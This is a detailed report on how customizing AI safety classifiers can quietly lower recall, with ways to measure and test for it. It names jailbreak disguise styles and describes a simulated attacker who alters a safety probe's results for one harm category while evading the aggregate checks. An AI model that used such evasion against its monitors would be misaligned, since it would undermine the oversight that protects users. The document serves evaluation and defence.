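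F1 on six general benchmarks mostly held steady or improved:

| Benchmark | Original version | Lowest after retraining | Final version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 79.7 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.0 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
| ChiSafetyBench | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| S-Eval | 93.7 | 91.1 | 94.7 |

The largest drop in a single round was 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation test, when Sangfor added the gambling data. The score recovered most of that loss in the next round. When Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds with three other base models, no benchmark score ended more than 1.7 points below where it started.

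This is good evidence against widespread forgetting but weaker evidence about rare harms, because each F1 score pools many kinds of harm and also counts false alarms.

#### Testing the release rule

Sangfor releases a new version if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back for new data. Anything in between gets a round of reinforcement learning that penalises missed harms more than false alarms.

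Sangfor's rule would allow a release after a 5-point drop in F1, which can mean a large loss of recall. After its own round, the guard caught 353 of the 357 harmful gambling messages and flagged six harmless ones. If the number of false alarms stayed the same, a 5-point drop in F1 would cut recall from 98.9% to about 89.5%, and the guard would miss 38 harmful messages instead of 4.

Small losses could also add up, because the rule compares each version only with the previous one. The guard's F1 on classical Chinese rose from 72.7 to 96.7 in the first round. If it then lost 5 points in each of the next five rounds, it would end at 71.7, slightly below its score before Sangfor fixed the problem. Comparing each version with the best earlier one, or setting a fixed minimum score, would prevent this.

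No score on an earlier threat fell by more than 0.8 points in one round. The score on classical Chinese fell in three successive rounds, but only by 1.4 points in total, to 96.2. Retraining from the base model each round probably helps, since damage to one version's weights doesn't carry over to the next. The rule would be riskier for an operator that kept fine-tuning the same guard.

The release rule also doesn't cover general benchmarks or threats that Sangfor hasn't yet found. In the role-play round, reinforcement learning raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.0 points on all five threats in the training data. But it lowered F1 from 73.2 to 68.7 on mathematical disguises, which Sangfor didn't add until the next round. This is one result from one run, but operators should worry about a classifier that improves on everything the release rule checks while getting worse on something it doesn't.

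#### Attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic

Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on three published attacks that use the same kinds of disguise. These sets contain only harmful messages, so recall can be calculated from their F1 scores. Between the original and final versions, recall rose from 60% to 89% on classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% on role-play, and from 56% to 86% on logical notation. The training therefore helped with attacks beyond Sangfor's own examples, though the tests can't show whether the guard also started flagging harmless messages in those styles.

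#### Domain data mixed with general data

Choi and colleagues, from the South Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, trained a guard called ExpGuard on a similar mixture. They used 19,907 examples from finance, healthcare and law, and 36,746 general ones, which made up about two thirds of the total. The general part included real conversations with chatbots, jailbreaks and existing safety datasets.

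ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% at classifying prompts and 15.3% at classifying responses on its own test, which domain experts labelled. Choi and colleagues describe its performance on eight public benchmarks as competitive. Both findings fit the idea that training on general data preserves general skills, but they don't establish it, because ExpGuard and WildGuard differ in more than their specialist data. To isolate the effect, Choi and colleagues would need to compare ExpGuard with the same model trained without the general examples.

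The ExpGuard team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them, so these specialist examples also didn't come from KakaoBank's customers. Whether some of the labels are right depends on the operator's rules. One prompt labelled harmful is a request for ways to profit from different odds at several bookmakers, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge isn't always illegal. If a bank considered this acceptable, it would count ExpGuard's flag as a false alarm, even though the flag matches the label.

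### Moving a classifier to another community

Reddit's communities, called subreddits, are a natural test of local customization because each has its own subjects, rules and volunteer moderators. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained a separate classifier for each of 15 large communities and tested it on the other communities' comments. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, so the study reconstructs moderators' past decisions and is not a live trial.

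For each community, the researchers took 5,000 comments moderators had removed and 5,000 they had left up. They trained LoRA weights for three general language models, with up to about 12 billion parameters, in one pass over 80% of these comments. The input also included the community's rules and the preceding comment.

The classifiers averaged 72.5% to 77.9% accuracy on their own communities, depending on the base model. GPT-4o, which received the same rules but no training, averaged 65.8%. Half of the test comments were harmful, so guessing would give 50%.

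Classifiers were less accurate when used on communities other than their own. In the three communities that Zhan and colleagues examined closely, classifiers from other communities averaged 58.0% accuracy on r/askscience, 63.7% on r/IAmA and 68.6% on r/movies. The classifiers from r/changemyview, r/nba and r/movies were the most accurate on other communities, averaging 64.6% to 67.8%.

Some of this loss came from the policy text. When the researchers tested a classifier on a new community, they kept the old community's rules in the input because they assumed the new community might not have written any. An operator that supplied the new community's rules might lose less accuracy.

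Local training wasn't always better. On r/AskReddit, where trained classifiers averaged only 60.4%, at least seven classifiers trained on other communities beat the local one for every base model. Perhaps r/AskReddit's moderators made less consistent decisions, which left less for a local classifier to learn.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether similarities in communities' sizes, descriptions and rules predicted which classifiers would transfer well, with a separate test for each community and base model. Four of the 135 tests were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about seven. The study therefore gives no reason to think that an operator can find a suitable classifier by choosing one from a business that seems similar to its own.

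The headline accuracy also makes the classifiers look more useful than they would be on live comments. The best model's average figures imply a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 22%. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular communities are antisocial. At that prevalence, only about 16% of the comments the model flagged would be antisocial. That might be good enough if human moderators reviewed the flagged comments, but automatic removal would delete more than five acceptable comments for every antisocial one.

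Moderators' decisions are an imperfect standard for judging classifiers. Members of r/changemyview award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, and joking about deltas breaks the rules. The classifiers flagged several such jokes that moderators had left up. These counted as false positives in the test, although the researchers concluded that the classifiers were right and the moderators had probably missed the comments.

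The classifiers also missed comments about war, political controversy and gender that larger general models caught. These misses resemble the loss of rare harms, but only a comparison with the same small models before training could show whether local training caused them.

Operators who avoid training by using a hosted model risk having the provider change it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, and the model's average recall on these communities fell from 55.7% to 44.7% while its precision rose from 73.6% to 76.3%. An operator relying on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service would have caught a fifth fewer harmful comments without changing anything. A customized guard on the operator's own machines at least stays the same until the operator retrains it.

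### The same classifier in different hands

Operators can report very different results from the same classifier. In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material and offered it free to vetted organisations. The classifier's model card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections for offline evaluation, online evaluation and testing by partners.

An offline test uses images with known labels, so it can measure recall. Online, the classifier processes whatever people upload, and nobody knows how many abusive images it missed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Images the new classifier flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse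 as those the existing tool flagged.

Those two figures describe the same improvement, since precision must rise by a factor of about 1.9 if the number of correct flags stays the same while total flags fall to 52% of their previous number. Neither figure measures the classifier's recall, because the old and new tools could be missing the same images.

The labelled tests revealed a gap between racial groups that these online figures can't show. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Overall recall can hide such a gap if the affected group is small, as it did for rare harms in the invented bank example.

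Three early partners reported results that sound comparable but measure different things:

| Partner | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to enforcement |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children | Recall on one kind of material |

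The figures from fal and invideo AI aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the classifier worked three times as well for fal. fal counted only high-confidence flags, and a reviewer can confirm that an image is abusive without the company banning anyone. A ban may also depend on the user's history or on evidence besides the image.

Precision depends on how common harm is in the traffic, so differences in traffic could produce a similar gap even if the partners measured the same thing. An operator therefore learns little about which classifier is better by comparing its precision with another company's, unless it also knows how common harm is on each service.

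### Why losses rarely appear in public

Operators learn about precision in their normal work, because people review many of the flagged messages. To measure recall, they also have to look for harm in unflagged messages. At the invented bank, the released guard misses 100 harmful messages a month among 989,110 unflagged ones, or about one in 9,900, so the bank could easily publish its precision every month without ever learning its recall.

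Companies also have reasons to keep bad results private. Rodriguez and colleagues cite fear of criticism and legal liability, and say that developers of other child-safety classifiers don't publish model cards at all. The racial gap OpenAI reported is therefore the only one published, and other classifiers could be better or worse. A company that publishes such a gap may look less safe than competitors that never measured theirs. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues say that social media platforms usually don't report how many comments they remove because the figure affects their public image.

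Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of the harms a guard misses would help people get past it. But an operator could share those results with customers or outside researchers without publishing the list.

Missing information about methods makes the problem worse. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, some child-safety classifiers learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined approach can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible. Its precision could still be high, so a customer who saw only that figure wouldn't know about these misses.

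The sources of these reports have interests of their own. Two researchers on the Sangfor study work for the company, and Ming did the research during an internship there. Sangfor benefits if customers believe that its guard adapts quickly without forgetting. Ming and colleagues did report the threat that their system couldn't handle, and they released nine test sets that outsiders can use to check other guards. But they give recall and false-positive rates for only two of the six threats, and no false-positive rate for ordinary live traffic.

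Companies are also more likely to write about projects that worked. An operator that noticed customization had damaged its guard would probably restore the old version without reporting the problem publicly. Suppose 1,000 operators customize their guards and half of the guards lose recall on rare harms. If one in 20 of the 500 affected operators tests for this, 25 will discover the loss. If one in ten of those publishes the result, outsiders will see two or three reports of damage, perhaps alongside dozens of reports of success. The shortage of published failures is therefore weak evidence that customization is safe.

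## How can an operator tell whether recall has fallen?

To measure recall, an operator needs harmful messages that it found without the guard's help. It can label some unflagged traffic or test the guard on harmful messages from elsewhere. Both methods require more examples than most people expect.

### What the review queue leaves out

Suppose the bank's customized guard catches 700 of the month's 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags 20,000 harmless ones. If reviewers read everything it flags, the bank knows the guard's precision is 3.4%. The other 300 harmful messages are among the 979,300 unflagged messages, which nobody reads.

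A random sample of 5,000 unflagged messages would contain about 1.5 of those misses on average. With a recall of 90% and the same false alarms, it would contain about 0.5. The sample would contain no misses 22% of the time in the first case and 60% of the time in the second, so the bank would learn very little from finding none.

Retraining on reviewers' labels can make a blind spot permanent. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates a lender that learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The lender's first dataset included no examples of repayment from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The model rejected everyone in that group, so it collected no evidence that it was wrong and kept rejecting them after every retraining.

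The lender's own records did not show the problem. On the data it had collected, its model's AUC (here, the chance that a random repayer scores above a random defaulter) was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a lender that started with representative data. On an unbiased sample, its AUC was 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other lender.

If reviewers see only flagged messages, a guard that never flags threats will never get labelled threats from them. If the bank also treats unflagged messages as safe training examples, it will teach the guard to repeat its 300 misses. One remedy Chien and colleagues consider is to approve some credit applicants at random, which can leave people with debts they can't repay. Having reviewers label a random sample of unflagged messages would be much less harmful, because it doesn't change how the bank's assistant treats any customer.

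### What user reports can prove

Reports of missed harm give an upper limit on recall. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that if a system correctly catches *T* harmful items and people report *C* others that the operator confirms, then

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{T}{T+C}$$

With 700 catches and 60 confirmed misses, the bank's recall is at most 92.1%. Even 37 confirmed misses would rule out a recall of 95%. This upper limit holds however few people report problems, as long as *T* includes everything harmful that the bank's systems caught and the confirmed reports are genuine misses.

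A lack of reports doesn't prove that recall has held up, though. This matters more for an AI assistant than for a social network, because often the only person who sees a harmful answer is the one who asked for it. Even at Pinterest, where many people see the same content, Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed reports correlated only weakly with measured prevalence.

### How many labels does it take?

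Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can estimate its recall. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) reviewed a sample of 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the decisions. They then read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 harmful. The service had labelled only six of those 27, so its estimated recall was 22%, even though its precision was high.

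With only 27 harmful posts, the 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from about 11% to 41%. The annotators also read replies without the rest of the conversation, so a moderator who saw all of it might have judged some replies differently.

The next table shows how the interval narrows as the number of harmful messages in the test grows, for a guard that catches 90% of them. The last column is the number of random messages the bank would have to label to find that many harmful ones if 0.1% of its messages are harmful.

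| Harmful messages | Caught | 95% interval for recall | Random messages to label |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 18 | 70–97% | 20,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% | 50,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% | 1,000,000 |

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general relationship. To estimate a recall *R* to within a margin *w* at prevalence π, the number of random labels must grow in proportion to

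$$\frac{R(1-R)}{w^2\,\pi}$$

The number of labels needed quadruples if the operator halves the margin of error or if prevalence is four times lower. Measuring accuracy takes far fewer labels because its formula doesn't include the prevalence, π. The bank could estimate its guard's accuracy to within one percentage point with about 750 labels.

For the bank's rare harms, random sampling is hopeless. At 30 in a million messages, finding 50 would take about 1.7 million labels.

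### Labelling where misses are likely

The bank can do better by labelling some kinds of message more often than others, then correcting for the difference. If a message had a chance $q_i$ of being in the labelled sample, it counts as $1/q_i$ messages. The recall estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,y_i/q_i}{\sum_i y_i/q_i}$$

where the sums cover the labelled messages, $y_i$ is 1 if message *i* is harmful, and $f_i$ is 1 if the guard flagged it.

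In stratified sampling, the bank divides its traffic into groups and picks a sampling rate for each. Suppose 200 of its 300 misses score just below the threshold and the other 100 score much lower. It labels all the flagged messages plus 5,000 unflagged ones:

| Group | Messages | Labelled | Each counts as | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 20,700 | 20,700 | 1 | 700 | 700 |
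| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Lower scores | 959,300 | 3,000 | 320 | 0 | 0 |

With the same 5,000 labels, the operator now finds 20 misses instead of one or two. Estimated recall is 700/900, or 78%, but true recall is 70%. The estimate is too high because the sample contained none of the 100 low-scoring misses, as would about 73% of such samples. If it had contained one, that message would have counted as 320 misses and the estimate would have been 57%.

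The bank should therefore report a range for recall. Even if it finds no harmful messages among 3,000, the rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 960 misses in the whole group. Recall could then be as low as 38%.

Score-weighted sampling gives each item its own probability of selection instead of dividing items into groups. In Pinterest's version, the probability increases with the item's views and its score from existing safety models. Pinterest also adds a small constant to the score so that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. Dobi and colleagues report that using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

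Operators can rely too much on the scores. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting items by their scores narrowed the confidence interval for prevalence by 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the scores made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the scores themselves did, because a few items with large corrections dominated the estimate.

Recall is also hard to measure because the messages that matter most are the ones the customized guard scored too low. The released guard's scores are a better guide to what the customized guard has started to miss. If the bank runs both guards on the same traffic and labels a large share of the messages that only the released guard flags, it should find many of the new misses. This won't find harms that both guards miss, so the bank still needs to label a random sample of the traffic.

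Operators can also look for messages that resemble known harms. Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled image posts and found the most similar unlabelled post to each in a pool of 40 million. Annotators judged 36 of the matches harmful. They had found only four misses in the same categories in the random sample of 1,000. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content? Evaluating Instruction- vs. Example-Driven Policy Operationalization* (2026) builds a test set partly from such lookalikes. Lookalikes are useful test cases, but operators can't simply add them to a recall estimate, because they aren't a random sample of the misses. Searching for them also won't reveal a harm that doesn't resemble anything the guard has caught.

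Labelling with a language model makes large samples affordable, but the model makes errors. If it wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, it would add about 980 false misses to the 300 real ones in the bank's unflagged traffic. Estimated recall would be 35%, half the true figure. Human reviewers should confirm every apparent miss before it enters the calculation.

### Why a familiar test set flatters the guard

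Test data from the same sources as the training data can make a classifier look far better than it is. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The data consisted of about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets.

AUC was 0.997 on test prompts from the training sources. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one held out. AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the gap between ordinary cross-validation and this stricter test was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

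The likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. If every message formatted like an Enron email is harmless, a classifier can label those messages correctly from their format alone. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also examined the 50 features with the most weight in one classifier. For 14 of them, leaving one of the datasets out of training cut the weight by at least half or reversed its sign. But removing those 14 features barely changed the AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim they caused the gap. Datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts also had a gap, so single-label datasets can't fully explain it.

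The 0.912 figure may slightly understate performance, because it pools scores from many separately trained classifiers that may use different scales. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%. Recall on unfamiliar sources ranged from 90.8% on AdvBench to 42.8% on HarmBench, though both contain plainly harmful requests. Seven standard remedies, including rebalancing the classes and training the classifier to ignore the source, failed to close the gap.

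The bank would repeat this mistake if it split its labelled messages at random into training and test sets. It could instead train without one whole product, department or month and test on that. This would show how well its training method works on unfamiliar local traffic, but not on harms absent from the bank's data.

### A release test in five steps

#### 1. Freeze a set of examples for every kind of harm

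The bank needs separate test examples of every harm it expects the guard to catch, including harms missing from its own traffic. It can take these from public datasets, past incidents and specialists, but it must never train the guard on them. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a similar system for sorting documents, which blocks a retrained classifier if its overall accuracy or its F1 on critical labels drops at all.

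Measuring each category separately matters because a loss in one can leave the totals almost unchanged. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls an update to the model underneath a safety probe. In some runs, the attacker shifted the results for one category of harm without triggering either the AUC check or the check on the estimated flag rate. Testing with labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the change every time.

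A frozen set also becomes less reliable if the operator keeps trying new guards on it until one passes. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all harmful. The search released one of them in 97.5% of trials without a correction for repeated attempts, and in 3.0% with one. A simple precaution is to keep a second set that nobody uses until the final decision.

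#### 2. Set both guards to the same false-positive rate

Next, the bank runs both guards on the same fresh sample of harmless local messages and sets each threshold to flag, say, 1% of them. Otherwise, a customized guard that flags more messages of every kind will appear to have better recall. Comparing AUCs can't replace this step, because AUC can stay almost the same while the false-positive rate changes.

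#### 3. Compare the guards message by message

Suppose the frozen set has 100 threats. The released guard catches 90 and the customized guard catches 81:

| | Customized guard catches | Customized guard misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released guard catches | 80 | 10 |
| Released guard misses | 1 | 9 |

McNemar's test uses only the 11 threats on which the guards disagree. If the guards were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1, in either direction, is

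$$2 \times \frac{1+11}{2^{11}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2%, which is good evidence of a real loss. If the bank ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples, the corresponding figure would be about 7%. Pairing helps because it removes the variation from threats that are easy or hard for both guards.

Finding no statistically significant drop in recall doesn't show that recall held up, because the test set may be too small to reveal a drop. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* simulated upgrades with 32 groups of 512 test items, in which one group got worse by slightly more than the permitted amount. A rule that released the upgrade unless it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence of an acceptable result in every group released it in 2.6%. The excess loss was tiny, which made it especially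 hard to detect, but the second rule is still better because it blocks an upgrade when the evidence is inconclusive.

The bank would choose the largest loss of recall it would accept, such as five points, and release the guard only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. In the example, the estimated loss is nine points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 15, so the guard fails. The limit should apply to recall rather than F1, because recall can fall a lot while F1 falls only slightly, as could happen under Sangfor's release rule.

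This standard requires many examples. Suppose two guards are equally good but disagree on 10% of harmful messages. The customized one would need about 250 examples in a category to have an 80% chance of passing. With 250 examples in each of ten independent categories, it would have only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 630 examples per category. An operator that can't collect that many will have to accept a wider limit for some categories or risk rejecting good guards.

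A smaller test can give noisy estimates of recall. Sandoval and Topcu allowed recall to fall by up to 5 points and tested each update on 300 labelled items, only some of which were harmful. The standard error of each recall estimate was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the loss they were trying to rule out.

#### 4. Count every output

The bank should count how often each guard produces each label, and how often it produces output the bank's software can't read. This takes minutes and would have shown that Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label disappeared after fine-tuning. If a label normally appears on 5% of messages, the chance that it appears on none of 60 messages is below 5%, so its absence from that many is already suspicious.

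#### 5. Check that the verdicts are stable

Finally, the bank runs the same messages through the same guard several times. Differences between these runs come from the software or from randomness in the output, and they limit how small a change the other steps can detect.

Processing messages in batches can change a few results. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that a small language model changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, or 0.19%, when inputs were processed in batches of 32 instead of one at a time. All 62 were near-ties between the top two tokens. Repeating the single-input run changed nothing, so batching caused the changes. Batching should be most likely to change a guard's verdict when the score is close to the threshold, so the bank should test the guard with the batch sizes it will use in production.

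Sampling the output at random adds much more variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often chat models switched between refusing and answering the same prompt. The average rate was 7.8% at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Computing a guard's score directly from its logits avoids the randomness of sampling a label.

A language model that supplies the test labels can be unstable too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model compared each of 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times at a temperature of 0, and its verdicts varied on 10 of the pairs. That task was harder than most moderation decisions, but the result is a reason to have people review the labels, then freeze them and use the same set for both guards.

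Results also vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained chat models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. The bank should therefore test the exact weights it plans to release. To learn whether a training method is safe in general, it needs to test several runs.

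The choice of test can also change the conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 judged many of these meaningless answers unsafe, which made a loss of ability look like a loss of safety. An operator that uses another guard to judge its test results should also read a sample of the outputs.

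### What monitoring can reveal after release

The number of flags is the easiest thing to monitor, but it barely changes when recall falls. If recall at the bank fell from 90% to 70%, the number of flags per month would drop from 20,900 to 20,700. Random variation alone would often produce a difference of 200 between two months.

Monitoring unlabelled traffic is better at detecting large, visible changes, such as a missing label, a surge of messages in a new language or a sudden shift in the scores. Operators still need to investigate these changes, because a change in the data may not affect performance, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out. A pure policy shift does not show up in unlabelled traffic, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed in tests of its own monitoring measures.

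Sandoval and Topcu tried to detect misses more directly. They trained small probes on a guard's internal representations to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong, and monitored "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately. They then added a new category of harm to simulated traffic, gradually raising its share from zero to 30%.

The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, by which point the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without added harm. A simpler monitor that compared the distribution of the guard's scores detected all 100 cases at a median of 13.4% and raised no false alarms.

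Those results are encouraging for detecting sudden surges of harmful traffic, but 11.5% of the bank's traffic would be 115,000 messages a month, and its 30 rare harmful messages would be far too few to trigger such an alarm. The monitor could also become less sensitive over time. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories in succession and added each to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic, two later categories, one of them fraud, triggered no alarm.

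Regular labelling can help the bank estimate overall recall, but it helps little with rare harms. If the bank labelled 5,000 random unflagged messages every month for a year, it would expect to find about 18 misses at a recall of 70% and six at 90%. That difference is large enough to tell the two apart if the guard and the traffic stayed much the same. But if the guard missed 15 of the 30 rare messages each month, the whole year's sample would contain only about one of those misses. For rare harms, the bank would have to keep rerunning its frozen set and adding new examples from outside its own traffic.

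## Which ways of customizing lose the least?

The safest ways to customize a guard don't change the released weights. An operator can adjust the threshold, write a new policy, store corrections or run a second guard beside the first, and can quickly undo any of these. Some problems, such as unfamiliar jargon, may still need training. In that case, mixing old examples into the new data is the best-supported way to limit the damage.

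### Moving the threshold

If an operator lowers the threshold, the guard still flags every message it flagged before. This can also work better than training, as Karne found with Qwen3Guard, though with twice as many false alarms on ordinary prompts. Raising the threshold makes the guard miss harmful messages it used to flag, starting with those that scored just above the old threshold. If the guard gives rare harms lower scores, recall will fall most for them, so the operator should check recall for each category.

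Neither changing the threshold nor recalibrating the guard can make it recognize a new harm, such as the request to obscure high haircuts, because both leave the ranking of messages the same.

### Writing a new policy

A guard that takes a written policy as input can adapt to new rules without further training, but only if its developer trained it to follow policies. In *AdaGuard* (2026), Feng, Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard the relevant policy with each example in DynaBench, a test of compliance with user-written rules. The 4-billion-parameter version caught only 1.9% of the violations and the 8-billion-parameter version caught 2.3%, because Qwen3Guard keeps using its own fixed harm categories.

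Feng and colleagues then trained all of Qwen3Guard's weights on 10,939 examples, most of them records of AI agents' actions, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples pair the same record with different policies, so that sending a document is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. In others, the policy stays the same but a fact changes, such as whether the user authorised the action. The resulting guard, AdaGuard, lists the rules an agent broke.

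The table gives accuracy on AdaGuard's own test, AdaptiveSafety, and on the rival guard DynaGuard's test, DynaBench. About half the examples in each test are violations, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard 4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
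| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Both guards do better on their own developers' test. The smallest AdaGuard scores 82.6% there and 31 points lower on the other test, where its precision and recall imply that it flagged 76% of the violations and 73% of the permitted examples. An operator who saw only the first score would not have known about the drop.

*PolicyShiftGuard* found a similar pattern with images. Its guards with 3 and 7 billion parameters were both about 86% accurate on policies seen in training. On policies held out of training, the smaller guard fell to 61.1% and the larger to 69.9%. People scored 88% on the policies seen in training and 90% on the held-out ones, so the held-out policies were probably not much harder inherently.

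Training on one fixed policy may even make a model worse at following others. In tests by Piao and colleagues, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7 overall across five image policies, while QwenGuard scored 32.8 with 7 billion parameters and 5.2 with 3 billion. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found a similar gap for text. WildGuard's average F1 on two tests of custom policies was 0.688, compared with 0.788 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with no guard training. These two models have different origins, so guard training may not explain the whole gap.

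Reasoning before the verdict helps with unfamiliar policies. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give verdicts directly, its F1 on the custom policies was 0.845. Training it to write out its reasoning first raised this to 0.878, and using only 500 training examples with reasoning still gave 0.864. On standard safety tests, reasoning added only about one point. The explanations averaged about 300 tokens, which slows the guard down. When they were cut to a single sentence, F1 was 0.854.

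OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also reason from a written policy, but at 20 and 120 billion parameters they are much larger than most guards. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 86% on each.

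In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, and that these models are too slow and expensive to run on all of a large platform's content. It recommends them for nuanced subjects, or when an operator has too few examples to train a classifier and can accept a delay. The bank's rare harms fit that description, since it sees only about 30 a month.

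PolicyLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, is among the faster guards. Ponak and colleagues describe it as quick enough for live chat because it returns scores without writing any text. Speed can also depend on how a guard takes in its policy. To apply Bluesky's rules with Shieldstral, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* had to run the guard ten times per post, once for each label. An unrelated guard from October 2026, also called AdaGuard, is meant to save time by writing out its reasoning only for policies it predicts will be difficult (*AdaGuard*, 2026).

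Small edits to a policy are a particular weakness. According to the model card for an earlier, 1-billion-parameter PolicyLM, as reproduced by the hosting company Baseten, the guard applies a policy as a whole and doesn't reliably follow changes to a single clause. The bank's new rule about splitting cash deposits is such a change, so before relying on it, the bank should run the same messages under the old and new texts and check that verdicts change for deposit-splitting and nothing else. The policy is part of the input for every message, so a careless edit could also weaken the detection of threats.

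### Storing corrections as rules

Operators often discover an exception to their policy only when the guard gets it wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the guard's weights unchanged. After each day's traffic, a large language model turns reported errors into general written rules, each with a verdict. One rule allows people to share public information even if they work in confidential roles. When similar reports call for opposite verdicts, the system adds narrower rules to separate them.

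When a new message arrives, LiSA looks up the most similar rules and adds them to the guard's input. If it finds no rules that it rates as reliable enough, the original guard runs without any added rules, so the verdict is the same as before customization.

A general rule based on one report could be wrong. LiSA therefore counts how often each general rule has proved right (*s*) and wrong (*c*), and uses a cautious estimate of its reliability:

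$$\text{Conf} = Q_\delta\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+c)\big)$$

The Beta distribution describes how uncertain the rule's true success rate is, and $Q_\delta$ is a low point in that distribution. With δ = 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is higher than $Q_\delta$. A rule that has been right once and never wrong scores 0.32, and one that has been right 20 times and never wrong scores 0.90. Simple accuracy would score both at 100%. The operator can require more confidence for rules that allow messages than for rules that block them.

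In simulated use with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard, LiSA raised average F1 on three tests of privacy and agent misuse from 0.818 to 0.962. When a fifth of the reports had the wrong label, F1 was 0.917 with the confidence check and 0.854 without it.

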